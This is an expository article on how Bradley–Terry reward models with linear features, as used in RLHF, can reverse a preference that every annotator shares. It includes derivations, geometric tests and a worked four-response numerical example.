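# How Bradley–Terry reward models with linear features can reverse a unanimous preference

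## Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons, and the demand of unanimity

A reward model is a function that takes an AI system's response to a prompt and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers rarely write this function by hand. They show human annotators pairs of responses, ask which of the two is better, and fit the function to the answers, usually by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Annotators often disagree, so the fitted scores are a compromise among them. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can score response b above response a even if every annotator prefers a.

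### From choices between responses to a trained language model

Reward models of this kind became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose procedure became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers have since added further stages, notably reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program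 can check, but RLHF is still the main method for training on preferences.

An annotator need not be a person. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists the usual sources of labels as human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written set of principles to guide the comparisons. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each such principle as an annotator, because a principle like "prefer the less toxic response" ranks any pair of responses, just as a person would.

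What a wrong ranking costs depends on the reinforcement learning step. Developers do not let the language model chase reward without limit; they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − (1/β) · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward. If the language model could take on any distribution at all, the optimum would multiply the starting probability of each response y by exp(β · r(y)) and then rescale everything to sum to one. Take two responses that the starting model generates equally often, and suppose the reward of b exceeds that of a by only 0.1. With β = 10 the trained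 model generates b about 2.7 times as often as a; with β = 30, about 20 times. So a small error in the reward can become a large one in the model's behaviour, if the optimisation is strong enough.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The statistical model is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who gave each competitor a positive number that he called its playing strength. Bradley and Terry formalised the model in 1952. The probability that one competitor beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can then be any real number, the probability that response a wins against response b becomes

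P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only differences count: adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were.

Maximum likelihood then picks the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term, ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), for each comparison. Changing the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and since −ln σ(z) = ln(1 + exp(−z)), each comparison contributes

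ln(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

to the total. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It is close to zero when the winner is far ahead, ln 2 (about 0.69) when the two rewards are equal, and close to the size of the gap when the loser is far ahead.

Suppose three annotators compare a with b, and two of them choose a. If d is the reward gap r(a) − r(b), the total loss is 2 ln(1 + exp(−d)) + ln(1 + exp(d)), which is about 2.08 at d = 0. Increasing d lowers the two terms from the majority and raises the one from the dissenter. These effects balance where σ(d) = 2/3, so the loss reaches its minimum of about 1.91 at d = ln 2, or about 0.69. At d = 2 the loss is back up to 2.38, because the dissenter's term has grown by more than the majority's terms have shrunk. The fitted model therefore gives a two-thirds probability that a is preferred to b, which matches the 2-to-1 vote.

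The calculation would be the same for two different groups of annotators. In the first, all three share the same view of the responses but choose noisily, each picking a two times out of three. In the second, two annotators always prefer a and the third always prefers b. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first group. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people hold different values, fitting a single reward aggregates their preferences, much as a voting rule does, as well as estimating something through noise. This is the reason to judge it by the standards that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, applies to voting rules.

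### Linear rewards on a frozen embedding

So far, each response could have whatever score fit the data, but a reward model for language must also score responses that no annotator has seen. The usual design adds a small final layer to a language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (its internal state at the last token, which marks the end of the response), and the final layer turns that list into one score. The conventional reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, add such a layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

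Now hold the language model fixed and fit only the final layer. Each response then has a fixed feature vector x, and the reward is a weighted sum

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

with one learned weight per feature. This is a linear reward. "Linear" refers to the features and not to the text: the map from text to features (the embedding) can be as complicated as one likes, so long as it stays frozen while the weights are fitted. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, use this reading to connect their mathematical model to practice. The connection is loose in one respect. Developers often train the embedding together with the final layer, and Halpern and colleagues accordingly describe the linear model as an "analytically convenient special case".

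Here a and b denote both the two responses and their feature vectors. The reward gap is then θ · (a − b), which depends only on the difference between the vectors. With weights θ = (0.4, 0.3), a response at (3, 1) has reward 1.5 and a response at (1, 2) has reward 1.0, a gap of 0.5. Any other pair that differs by (2, −1) has the same gap, so a response at (7, 4) also beats one at (5, 5) by 0.5. Any change to θ changes both gaps by the same amount. Fitting θ is logistic regression with the difference vectors as inputs and no intercept.

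Shared weights also rule out some rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the simplest case, in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in descending order of the feature and a negative weight in ascending order, so no linear reward can produce the other four of the six possible rankings.

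### Linear annotators and complete comparisons

Ge and colleagues assume that a linear reward can represent each individual annotator's preferences, which rules out the lack of such a reward as the reason a method fails to honour them. Each annotator, whether a person or a principle, has a weight vector v, unknown to whoever fits the reward, and prefers a to b exactly when v · a > v · b, with no ties. Such an annotator is called a linear annotator. Only the direction of v matters, since doubling it changes no preference, and different annotators may have quite different directions.

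The assumption has some independent support in the case of written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy motivate it with the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a language model's embedding space. If "helpful" is such a direction, a principle that favours the more helpful response ranks responses by how far they lie along it. Hollender and Kraiczy call the assumption a simplifying one, and think it more realistic for a small number of principles than for a crowd of human raters.

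The data are just as favourable. Every annotator compares every pair of responses exactly once, an arrangement that goes by the name of complete comparisons below. Six responses form 15 pairs, so five annotators would supply 75 comparisons. If n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, the total loss is the sum of

n(a, b) · ln(1 + exp(θ · b − θ · a))

over all ordered pairs of distinct responses. Real datasets look nothing like this, as an annotator typically judges a few pairs out of an enormous number. For a negative result, though, the unrealistic assumption works in the right direction. As Ge and colleagues observe, a failure under complete comparisons is a stronger finding, because nobody can blame it on missing data or on some pairs having been compared more often than others.

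Sometimes no weight vector attains the lowest loss, so the fitted ranking is not yet well defined. Suppose a single annotator prefers a to b, and the only feature equals 1 for a and 0 for b. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−θ)), which is about 0.31 at θ = 1 and about 0.007 at θ = 5. It keeps falling towards zero as θ grows but never reaches it, so no θ is best. There is still hardly any doubt that a should rank above b, because positive weights can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, while a weight of zero or below leaves it at 0.69 or more.

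Ge and colleagues turn this observation into a general rule. A ranking counts as an output of the fitting method if the weight vectors that produce it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its greatest lower bound over all weight vectors. At least one such ranking always exists, because a finite set of responses has only finitely many rankings and together their weight vectors cover the whole space. When a single weight vector minimizes the loss and gives no two responses the same reward, the rule returns only the ranking that vector produces.

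Disagreement among annotators usually makes the rule unnecessary. When annotators rank a pair in different orders, the loss includes a term for each direction, so it grows without bound as the gap between the two rewards grows in either direction. Hollender and Kraiczy note that when the difference vectors of these disputed pairs span the feature space, the terms together implicitly limit the size of θ. A finite best fit then exists.

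### Pareto optimality

Two responses form a unanimous pair if all annotators rank them in the same order. A fitting method satisfies Pareto optimality, which economists and voting theorists also call unanimity, if the learned reward gives r(a) > r(b) whenever all annotators prefer a to b, for every set of responses and every group of annotators. The requirement does not apply to pairs on which annotators disagree. For example, if the annotators are the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a response that does better than another on all three must receive the higher reward.

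Nasipuri and colleagues require the inequality to be strict. Under the weaker condition r(a) ≥ r(b), a model with every weight set to zero would satisfy every unanimous pair, whatever the annotators preferred, because it gives every response a reward of zero. A tie on a unanimous pair therefore violates Pareto optimality, but a reversal, r(b) > r(a), is worse because the learned reward then ranks the two responses in the opposite order to every annotator.

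The unanimity requirement covers all possible cases, so a single counterexample shows that a method violates it, even if the method satisfies it on every dataset anyone has collected. It is still a weak requirement by the standards of voting theory. Every standard voting rule satisfies it in the classical setting, where the rule may return any ranking, and so does Bradley–Terry fitting when each response has its own free score. Pairwise majority voting can produce cycles, and different rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, but no standard rule ranks b above a when every voter prefers a to b.

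Ge et al. (NeurIPS 2024) proved that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee Pareto optimality. The reward with the lowest loss can rank b above a when every annotator prefers a to b, even if each annotator's preferences follow a linear reward and every annotator compares every pair. The same failure occurs for any loss that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected option's reward rises relative to the chosen option's.

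## When a reversed unanimous preference counts as a fault of the fitting method

A fitted linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference without Bradley–Terry fitting being at fault. Sometimes no linear reward on the given features agrees with the annotators, so every method that returns a linear reward must fail. In other cases, the recorded comparisons are too few or too noisy to show what the annotators prefer. The theorem of Ge and colleagues matters because it holds even when both explanations are ruled out.

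### Agreements that no linear reward can honour

Suppose responses a, b and c have a single feature, equal to 0 for a, 0.1 for b and 1 for c, and every annotator ranks c first, a second and b last. Bradley–Terry fitting gives the feature a weight of about 3.6, so the reward of b is about 0.36 higher than that of a, although every annotator prefers a. This reversal is hard to blame on the loss, because no weight orders all three pairs correctly. A positive weight reverses only this pair, a negative weight reverses the other two, and a weight of zero ties all three responses.

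Nasipuri and colleagues use Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities, to recognise such cases. The theorem applies to the differences obtained by subtracting the loser's feature vector from the winner's in each unanimous pair. Some θ ranks all the pairs correctly unless a combination of these differences, with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, c − a is 1 and a − b is −0.1, so 0.1(c − a) + (a − b) = 0. The same combination of the two reward gaps is then zero for every θ, so the gaps cannot both be positive.

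Richer features can remove the conflict. If we add the square of the feature as a second feature, the weights −1 and 5 give a, b and c rewards of 0, −0.05 and 4, which is the order everyone wanted. Nasipuri and colleagues also show that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses if the feature vectors are in general position, meaning that they avoid coincidences such as three points on one line. Preference datasets usually contain far more than d + 1 responses.

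### Missing and noisy comparisons

Incomplete data can produce an apparent reversal even without features. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once, with no other comparisons. Each pair looks unanimous because all its recorded comparisons agree. But the results form a cycle, so any scores other than a three-way tie reverse at least one of them. The Bradley–Terry fit with a free score for each alternative puts a about 4.7 above b, with c halfway between, which reverses the two pairs that were compared once. That seems right, because the 100 wins for a over b outweigh the two single comparisons. The dataset also contains no real unanimity, because a single vote for b over c doesn't show what everyone else prefers.

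Noise can also cause a reversal. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b but picks the wrong response one time in three. If three annotators compare the pair once each, b wins the majority about 26% of the time, and a fit to those three choices gives b the higher score. With 101 comparisons, the chance is below one in a thousand. More data therefore removes a reversal caused by this kind of noise, but not one caused by the fitting method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies this idea to the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, using 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair and thirty random seeds. It takes the results as confirmation that Bradley–Terry fitting and a rule that directly enforces unanimous pairs differ in whether they respect unanimity.

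### With linear annotators, a suitable reward always exists

If the comparisons are complete and recorded without error, neither missing data nor noise can explain a reversal. Unsuitable features can't explain it either if the annotators are linear, because a reward with θ equal to any one annotator's weight vector v ranks every unanimous pair correctly. When all annotators prefer a to b, this annotator does too, so v · a > v · b.

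The argument shows only that at least one linear reward preserves every unanimous preference, not that a fitting method should copy one annotator and ignore the rest. Ge and colleagues use the same fact to guarantee that their alternative to loss-based fitting can always return a ranking. When Bradley–Terry fitting reverses a unanimous preference under these assumptions, a linear reward that avoids the reversal exists, but the fitting selects another with a lower total loss. The loss is convex in θ and the theorem concerns its true minimum, so poor optimisation does not explain the reversal.

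The assumption of linear annotators is demanding, however. Six responses with two features have at most 30 rankings that a linear reward can produce, out of 720, and each annotator must hold one of the 30. Nasipuri and colleagues object that one cannot test the assumption without collecting complete rankings. On real data, then, it is worth checking directly whether the features are to blame. Ge and colleagues describe a linear programme that does this, by looking for a θ that satisfies

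θ · a ≥ θ · b + 1

for every unanimous pair in which a is the preferred response. The 1 is only a choice of scale, since multiplying θ by a large enough number turns any set of positive gaps into gaps of at least 1. If the programme has a solution, some linear reward honours all the unanimous pairs, and the reversal needs another explanation.

### Why free scores respect unanimity

If each response has its own score, Bradley–Terry fitting on complete comparisons never reverses a unanimous preference. This follows from the condition for minimizing the loss.

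Let n annotators compare every pair among m responses. A change in the score r(a) affects only the comparisons that involve a. For the comparisons between a and some other response x, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) simplifies to

n · σ(r(a) − r(x)) − n(a, x)

because n(a, x) and n(x, a) add up to n. The first term is the number of wins over x that the fitted model expects for a, and n(a, x) is the number that a actually has. At a finite minimum these differences sum to zero over all the other responses, so

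total wins of a = n · (sum of σ(r(a) − r(x)) over all x other than a).

Each response's expected wins therefore equal its observed wins. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back to Zermelo's paper.

Now suppose that all annotators prefer a to b. In each annotator's ranking, a beats every response that b beats, and it also beats b. So a has at least n more wins than b in total. To turn this into a statement about scores, add n/2 to both sides of the identity, which amounts to letting each response tie with a copy of itself. The right-hand side is then the same function for every response,

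f(t) = n · (σ(t − r(x₁)) + … + σ(t − r(x_m))),

evaluated at that response's own score. Since f is strictly increasing, more wins always go with a higher score, and r(a) > r(b). Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, so the free-score model orders responses exactly as that rule does.

Suppose two annotators rank a above b above c, and a third ranks c above a above b. Then a has five wins, and b and c have two each. The fitted scores of b and c are equal, and the score of a is higher by ln 5, about 1.61. Under the model, a beats each of the others with probability 5/6, which over three annotators gives the required five expected wins. These probabilities are wrong for the individual pairs, since all three annotators prefer a to b and only two prefer a to c, but the model still ranks a above b.

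The proof assumed a finite minimum. Noothigattu and colleagues show that, for a connected set of comparisons, one exists exactly when a chain of recorded wins leads from every response to every other. If the data are complete and some pair lacks such a chain, the responses fall into tiers, and every annotator prefers each response in a higher tier to each response in a lower one. Fitting then pushes the tiers' rewards apart without limit, in the order every annotator prefers, and the win-count argument applies within each tier.

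### What Noothigattu and colleagues proved about uneven data

Complete comparisons simplify the proof, but free scores also preserve agreement in some datasets without them. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood score of a is at least as high as that of b under two conditions. First, a beats b more often than b beats a. Second, for every third response x, a has strictly more wins over x and strictly fewer losses to x than b has. The result holds for every model, including Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of a win is a strictly increasing function of the score difference.

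They prove this by exchanging two scores. Suppose the best fit gave b a higher score than a, and we swapped those scores and left the others unchanged. The comparisons between a and b would fit better, because a won more of them. The comparisons with each third response would also fit better, because a has the stronger record and would now have the higher score. The original fit therefore could not have been the best. This argument doesn't rule out equal scores, since swapping them changes nothing, so the theorem guarantees only that a's score is at least as high as b's.

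Strictly read, the theorem does not cover every unanimous pair in complete data. In the three-annotator example, a and b both beat c twice, so a does not have strictly more wins over c than b does. The direct comparisons between a and b are still enough for the swap to improve the fit, and the win-count proof supplies the strict inequality. The theorem's advantage is that it allows different numbers of comparisons for different pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues had pooled, noisy data in mind. If each annotator's own scores put a above b, the conditions hold with high probability once each annotator has made enough comparisons.

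The free-score model can still reverse a majority preference that is not unanimous. In another of their datasets, a beats b and c by 3 to 2 each, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, about 0.32 for b and about −1.26 for c, so b ranks first although a beats it head to head. When they sampled three-response datasets with consistent majorities uniformly at random, the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted a majority in 16.6% of them. Linear rewards and free scores can therefore both override a majority, but free scores never reverse a unanimous pair in complete data.

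### A geometric test for the fitted weights

A linear annotator's preference between a and b depends only on the difference x = a − b, so unanimity can be defined for directions in feature space without listing any responses. Hollender and Kraiczy use this to state a stronger form of Pareto optimality, which requires θ · x to be positive for every direction x that all annotators favor, even if no pair in the data has that difference. They require this because a reward model also has to score responses outside its training data.

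Let v₁, …, vₙ be the annotators' weight vectors, and assume that there is at least one direction on which they all agree. Then θ passes this stronger test exactly when

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ

for some coefficients λ that are all non-negative and not all zero. The vectors of this form make up a cone, which contains every possible compromise between the annotators' weights.

Any nonzero θ in the cone passes, because if every vᵢ · x is positive, then θ · x is a sum of non-negative terms with at least one positive term. Averaging the annotators' weight vectors, if they were known, would therefore never reverse a unanimous pair. The converse follows from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. If θ lies outside the cone, there is a direction x for which θ · x is negative but no vᵢ · x is. Some annotators may be indifferent along x, but adding a small enough multiple of a direction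 they all prefer makes every vᵢ · x positive and keeps θ · x negative, so θ reverses a unanimous preference. The zero vector also fails, because it ties every pair.

With two features, a diagram can show the test. Suppose one annotator's weight vector points east, at 0 degrees, and another's points 60 degrees anticlockwise from it. Each annotator prefers a to b when a − b points less than 90 degrees from their own vector. That range is −90 to 90 degrees for the first annotator and −30 to 150 for the second, so both prefer a when a − b points between −30 and 90 degrees. The cone of safe weights is narrower, running from 0 to 60 degrees between the two vectors. If the fitted θ points at 80 degrees, the model gives a the higher reward only when a − b points between −10 and 170 degrees. It therefore reverses the unanimous preference between −30 and −10 degrees. At −20 degrees, for example, both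 annotators prefer a, but the model gives b the higher reward.

The requirement is weaker for a finite set of responses, because θ · (a − b) has to be positive only for the unanimous pairs that actually occur. If the only such pair has a difference at 40 degrees, the same θ at 80 degrees ranks it correctly. A reversal therefore implies that the weights are outside the cone, but weights outside the cone don't always cause a reversal. When there are few annotators and many features, the fitted θ would land inside the cone only by coincidence. Three principles span at most three dimensions of a feature space that may have hundreds, so almost any fitted θ reverses some conceivable unanimous preference, though not necessarily one between responses in the set.

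### Shared weights and disagreement elsewhere

When comparisons are complete and annotators are linear, a reversal can occur only if the model uses shared weights and annotators disagree on at least one pair. Disagreement alone cannot cause a reversal, because the win-count proof shows that a model with a free score for each option preserves unanimous preferences however much annotators disagree on other pairs.

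Shared weights alone are not enough to cause a reversal either. If the annotators agree on every pair, scaling up any one annotator's v drives the total loss towards zero, as it does with a single annotator. A reward with a tie or a reversal cannot bring the loss close to zero, so the fitted ranking is the one that every annotator holds. This argument assumes that the weights can grow without limit. If their size is capped, a reversal can occur even with a single annotator.

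When both ingredients are present, the two proofs for free scores break down. Swapping the rewards of a and b while leaving the others alone is usually impossible, because any change to θ also moves the rewards of third responses. The matching of wins weakens too. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero now gives one equation for each feature j,

sum over all responses x of xⱼ · (expected wins of x − observed wins of x) = 0,

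in place of one equation for each response. With six responses and two features, there are two such equations. A response can have more expected wins than observed ones, provided that errors on other responses cancel the excess in both sums, and so b can end up with a higher reward than a despite having fewer wins.

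## How comparisons with other responses and correlated features reverse the learned ranking

If we group the best-fit equations by pair instead of by response, we can see which comparisons determine the weights and why a unanimous pair may have very little influence on them.

### The optimum condition

Take a pair of responses a and b. Let d = a − b be the difference between their feature vectors, and let p be the share of annotators who prefer a. Per annotator, the pair adds

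p · ln(1 + exp(−θ · d)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + exp(θ · d))

to the loss. The derivative of this expression with respect to the reward gap θ · d is σ(θ · d) − p, which is the model's probability that a wins minus the share of votes that a actually won. A small change in the weight θⱼ changes the gap by dⱼ times as much, so the gradient with respect to the weights is this error multiplied by d. At a finite minimum the gradients of all the pairs cancel:

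sum over pairs of (σ(θ · d) − p) · d = 0.

It makes no difference which response of a pair comes first, because swapping them flips the sign of both factors.

Each pair therefore contributes an error times a difference vector d. The error lies between −1 and 1. For a unanimous pair, p equals 1, so the error is −1/2 when the model gives the two responses equal scores, and it never falls below −1, however much higher the model scores the wrong response. If a and b have almost the same features, d is short and the contribution is small, even though every annotator agrees.

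Doubling d doubles the model's reward gap but doesn't change any linear annotator's preference, so the votes don't depend on the length of d. The vote can still be 3 to 0 when the two responses are almost identical, but the model then needs very large weights to give them clearly different rewards.

The free-score model avoids this problem because any two responses are the same distance apart in feature space. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats it as a special case of the linear model in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

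The two responses in a unanimous pair, a and b, are also compared with other responses. Among m responses, each annotator compares a with b once, but compares one of the two with a third response 2(m − 2) times, which is 4 times when m is 4 and 196 times when m is 100. If a and b are close together, a − x and b − x are nearly the same vector for every third response x, so comparing a with x affects the weights in nearly the same way as comparing b with x. The weights that fit these comparisons also determine the sign of θ · (a − b), largely as a by-product.

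In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how the distance between two responses' representations affects gradients in reward models built on language models. For the final linear layer, the size of a pair's gradient is exactly the prediction error times this distance. When they grouped preference pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, a reasoning pair might consist of a correct program and a copy with one logical error. The reasoning pairs were the closest together and had the smallest average gradients.

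These measurements concern single updates during training, not the ranking at the optimum. A small gradient does not reverse a preference by itself, because when annotators agree on every pair, the weights can grow until even the shortest pair has a large reward gap.

### Why the weights cannot simply grow

Hollender and Kraiczy compare a limit on the size of the weights to a budget. Longer difference vectors and more frequent directions have more influence on how the fit allocates it. They illustrate this with a single annotator and three responses. Suppose the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's own rewards are 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.05 for c, so the annotator's ranking from best to worst is a, c, b.

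Without a limit on the length of θ, the fit would reproduce this ranking. The annotator's weights point 63 degrees away from the first axis, but when θ must have length 1, the best θ points only about 3 degrees away from it. Two of the three comparisons are between a and a response at least one unit away, and both depend mainly on the first feature. The third compares c with b, which are only 0.14 apart. At the best θ, c has a reward of about −0.09 and b has 0, which reverses the annotator's preference.

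When annotators disagree, their disagreement limits the weights even if no limit is imposed. A 2-to-1 vote fits best at a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, and large weights would push the gaps of disputed pairs far beyond this value. The weights chosen for the disputed pairs then determine the gap of a short unanimous pair.

### Four responses and three annotators

Four responses are enough to show the whole mechanism. The arrangement below adapts one by Hollender and Kraiczy to simpler coordinates, and its figures are original calculations, not published results. The responses are

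c1 = (0, 0), c0 = (δ, δ), c2 = (1, −1), c3 = (3, −2),

where δ is a small positive number. Two annotators value only the first feature, and one values only the second. The two rank the responses c3, c2, c0, c1, from best to worst. The third annotator's ranking is c0, c1, c2, c3. All three prefer c0 to c1, and they split 2 to 1 on each of the other five pairs.

The reward gap between c0 and c1 is δ(θ₁ + θ₂), so a reversal occurs exactly when θ₁ + θ₂ < 0. Any reward that gives both features positive weight ranks c0 above c1, as does one that matches either kind of annotator.

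When δ = 0, c0 and c1 have the same features, so their comparison adds a constant to the loss and does not affect the optimal weights. In each of the other five pairs, the majority's vote share p is 2/3. The majority choice's features minus the minority choice's are (1, −1) for two of these pairs, (3, −2) for another two, and (2, −1) for the pair of c3 and c2.

The logistic function makes the equations awkward to solve by hand, but near zero it is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. For gaps up to 0.9 the error is below 0.015. Using this line amounts to replacing the loss with a quadratic function, and the optimum condition becomes

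θ ≈ 4M⁻¹s.

Here M is the sum of the products d dᵀ over the pairs, and s is the sum of (p − 1/2) · d. In the example, M has rows (24, −16) and (−16, 11), and s = (10/6, −7/6). The determinant of M is 24 · 11 − 16² = 8, which gives

θ ≈ (−1/6, −2/3).

Solving the exact equations numerically gives (−0.165, −0.686), so the approximation is close. Both weights are negative, although no annotator objects to having more of either feature. Their sum is about −0.85, so if c0 moves slightly away from c1 along the diagonal, its reward falls below that of c1.

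### Vote shares that do not grow with distance

The negative weights come partly from the votes. Taken alone, each disputed pair would fit best with a gap of 0.69. But c3's lead over c1 must equal its lead over c2 plus c2's lead over c1, so the three gaps cannot all be 0.69. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Around the cycle from c3 to c2 to c1 and back to c3, they add up to 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

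The fit therefore has to compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, up to a constant and a scale factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed vote shares and the model's probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Since c0 and c1 coincide, the comparisons of c2 and c3 with that point each count twice, while the comparison between c2 and c3 counts once. The best fit puts c2 ahead of c1 by 0.52, c3 ahead of c1 by 0.88 and c3 ahead of c2 by 0.36. These leads give probabilities of 63%, 71% and 59%. The observed vote share is 67% for each pair, so the error is largest for c2 and c3, the pair that counts only once.

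These rewards determine the weights, because two features are just enough to produce any two leads over c1:

θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.52 and 3θ₁ − 2θ₂ = 0.88.

The ratio of the two leads explains why both weights are negative. A reward that used only the first feature would give c3 three times the lead of c2, because the feature is 3 for c3 and 1 for c2. A reward that used only the second feature, with a negative weight, would give c3 twice the lead of c2. The fitted ratio is about 1.7. A ratio below 2 with c2 still ahead of c1 requires a negative weight on the first feature as well.

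Annotators who value only the first feature do care that c3 is further away, in that its feature is three times as large, but their votes don't reflect this. They vote once for c3 over c1 and once for c2 over c1, so the vote shares are identical.

The outcome would change if the shares grew with distance in the right way. Suppose the annotators chose noisily, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, according to a shared reward with weights (2/3, 1/3), the average of the three annotators' vectors. Over many comparisons, c2 would beat c1 about 58% of the time, c3 would beat c2 about 73%, and c3 would beat c1 about 79%. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the preference probabilities when the reward model can represent them. Here it would also recover the weights (2/3, 1/3), and c0 would rank above c1. The responses and their features are the same as before, so the features alone do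 not cause the reversal.

### Correlation between the features

The features still matter a great deal. Across the five disputed pairs, the differences in the first feature have a correlation of

−16 / √(24 · 11) ≈ −0.985

with the differences in the second. (This is the correlation around zero, not around the mean, since the model has no intercept.) When one response has much more of the first feature than another, it almost always has correspondingly less of the second.

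These two kinds of annotator disagree about a pair only if one response has more of the first feature and the other has more of the second. The two feature differences therefore have opposite signs in every disputed pair, so their correlation across those pairs must be negative. Its exact value, −0.985, depends on where c2 and c3 lie.

Fitting each feature alone shows the effect of the correlation. With only the first feature, the quadratic approximation gives a weight of 4 · (10/6) / 24, or about 0.28, and the exact weight is about 0.29. The weight is positive, as expected, because the majority always favours the response with more of the first feature. With only the second feature, the exact weight is about −0.45. Nobody prefers less of that feature, but the responses that win by 2 to 1 always have less of it, so a low value is a proxy for the majority's actual reason.

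With both features, the model predicts the votes mostly from the second. The second feature's weight falls further, to −0.69, and the first feature's weight changes from 0.29 to −0.17. The first feature now only corrects the prediction based on the second. Without that correction, the model would put c3 about 1.37 ahead of c1, twice the gap that fits a 2-to-1 vote.

The correlation also makes the loss very flat in the direction of θ₁ + θ₂, the sum that alone determines the order of c0 and c1. If both weights move from the best fit by the same amount, the quadratic loss increases in proportion to 24 + 32 + 11 = 67 when they move in opposite directions, but only to 24 − 32 + 11 = 3, about 22 times less, when they move in the same direction. Disputed comparisons therefore constrain the sum only weakly.

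Zhu and colleagues use the same matrix, divided by the number of comparisons, to bound the error of maximum likelihood when choices are noisy and the true reward is linear. Their bound is loosest in directions that the comparisons barely cover. The votes in the four-response example have no noise, so collecting the same votes again would not change the weights.

The flatness also affects training. According to the quadratic approximation, gradient descent from zero weights first reaches roughly (0.19, −0.13). The sum of the weights is still positive there, so if c0 and c1 were slightly separated, they would be ranked correctly. The weights then drift slowly along the flat direction to the reversed optimum, so stopping training early would avoid the reversal in this example.

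### The fit when the two responses differ

Now let c0 and c1 differ, so that the unanimous votes can influence the weights. At δ = 0.02, with all weights at zero, the gradient from the unanimous pair has length 0.014. The gradient from the pair of c3 and c1 is over forty times as long, at 0.60, although the annotators disagree about that pair. The exact fits for several values of δ follow.

| δ | θ₁ | θ₂ | Reward of c0 minus reward of c1 |
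|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.165 | −0.686 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.021 | −0.470 | −0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.108 | −0.280 | −0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.395 | 0.128 | 0.052 |

At δ = 0.02 the model ranks c1 above c0, against the preference of all three annotators. At δ = 0.04 it still does, although the weight of the first feature is now positive, because the order reverses whenever the sum of the two weights is negative. At δ = 0.10 both weights are positive and the order is correct.

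The number of wins shows how the model can get the unanimous pair wrong and still satisfy the optimum condition. Each response takes part in nine comparisons, three with each of the other responses. At δ = 0.02 the numbers are:

| Response | Observed wins | Wins expected by the model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | 6 | 6.06 | 0.877 |
| c2 | 5 | 4.85 | 0.449 |
| c1 | 2 | 3.56 | 0 |
| c0 | 5 | 3.53 | −0.010 |

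The linear model predicts about 1.5 fewer wins for c0 than it actually had, and about 1.5 more for c1. The free-score model would not allow such errors. In the linear model, they almost cancel when multiplied by the feature values, because they have opposite signs and c0 and c1 have almost the same features. For the first feature, multiplying each response's error by its feature value gives −0.147 for c2, 0.176 for c3, −0.029 for c0 and 0 for c1, which add up to zero.

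Reversing the pair lowers the loss only slightly. The total loss over the 18 comparisons is 12.48 with all weights at zero, 11.739 with the best weights that do not reverse the pair, and 11.728 with the best weights overall. The fitting method still selects the reversal because it minimizes total loss, which gives the three votes on this pair the same weight as any others and includes no penalty for contradicting every annotator.

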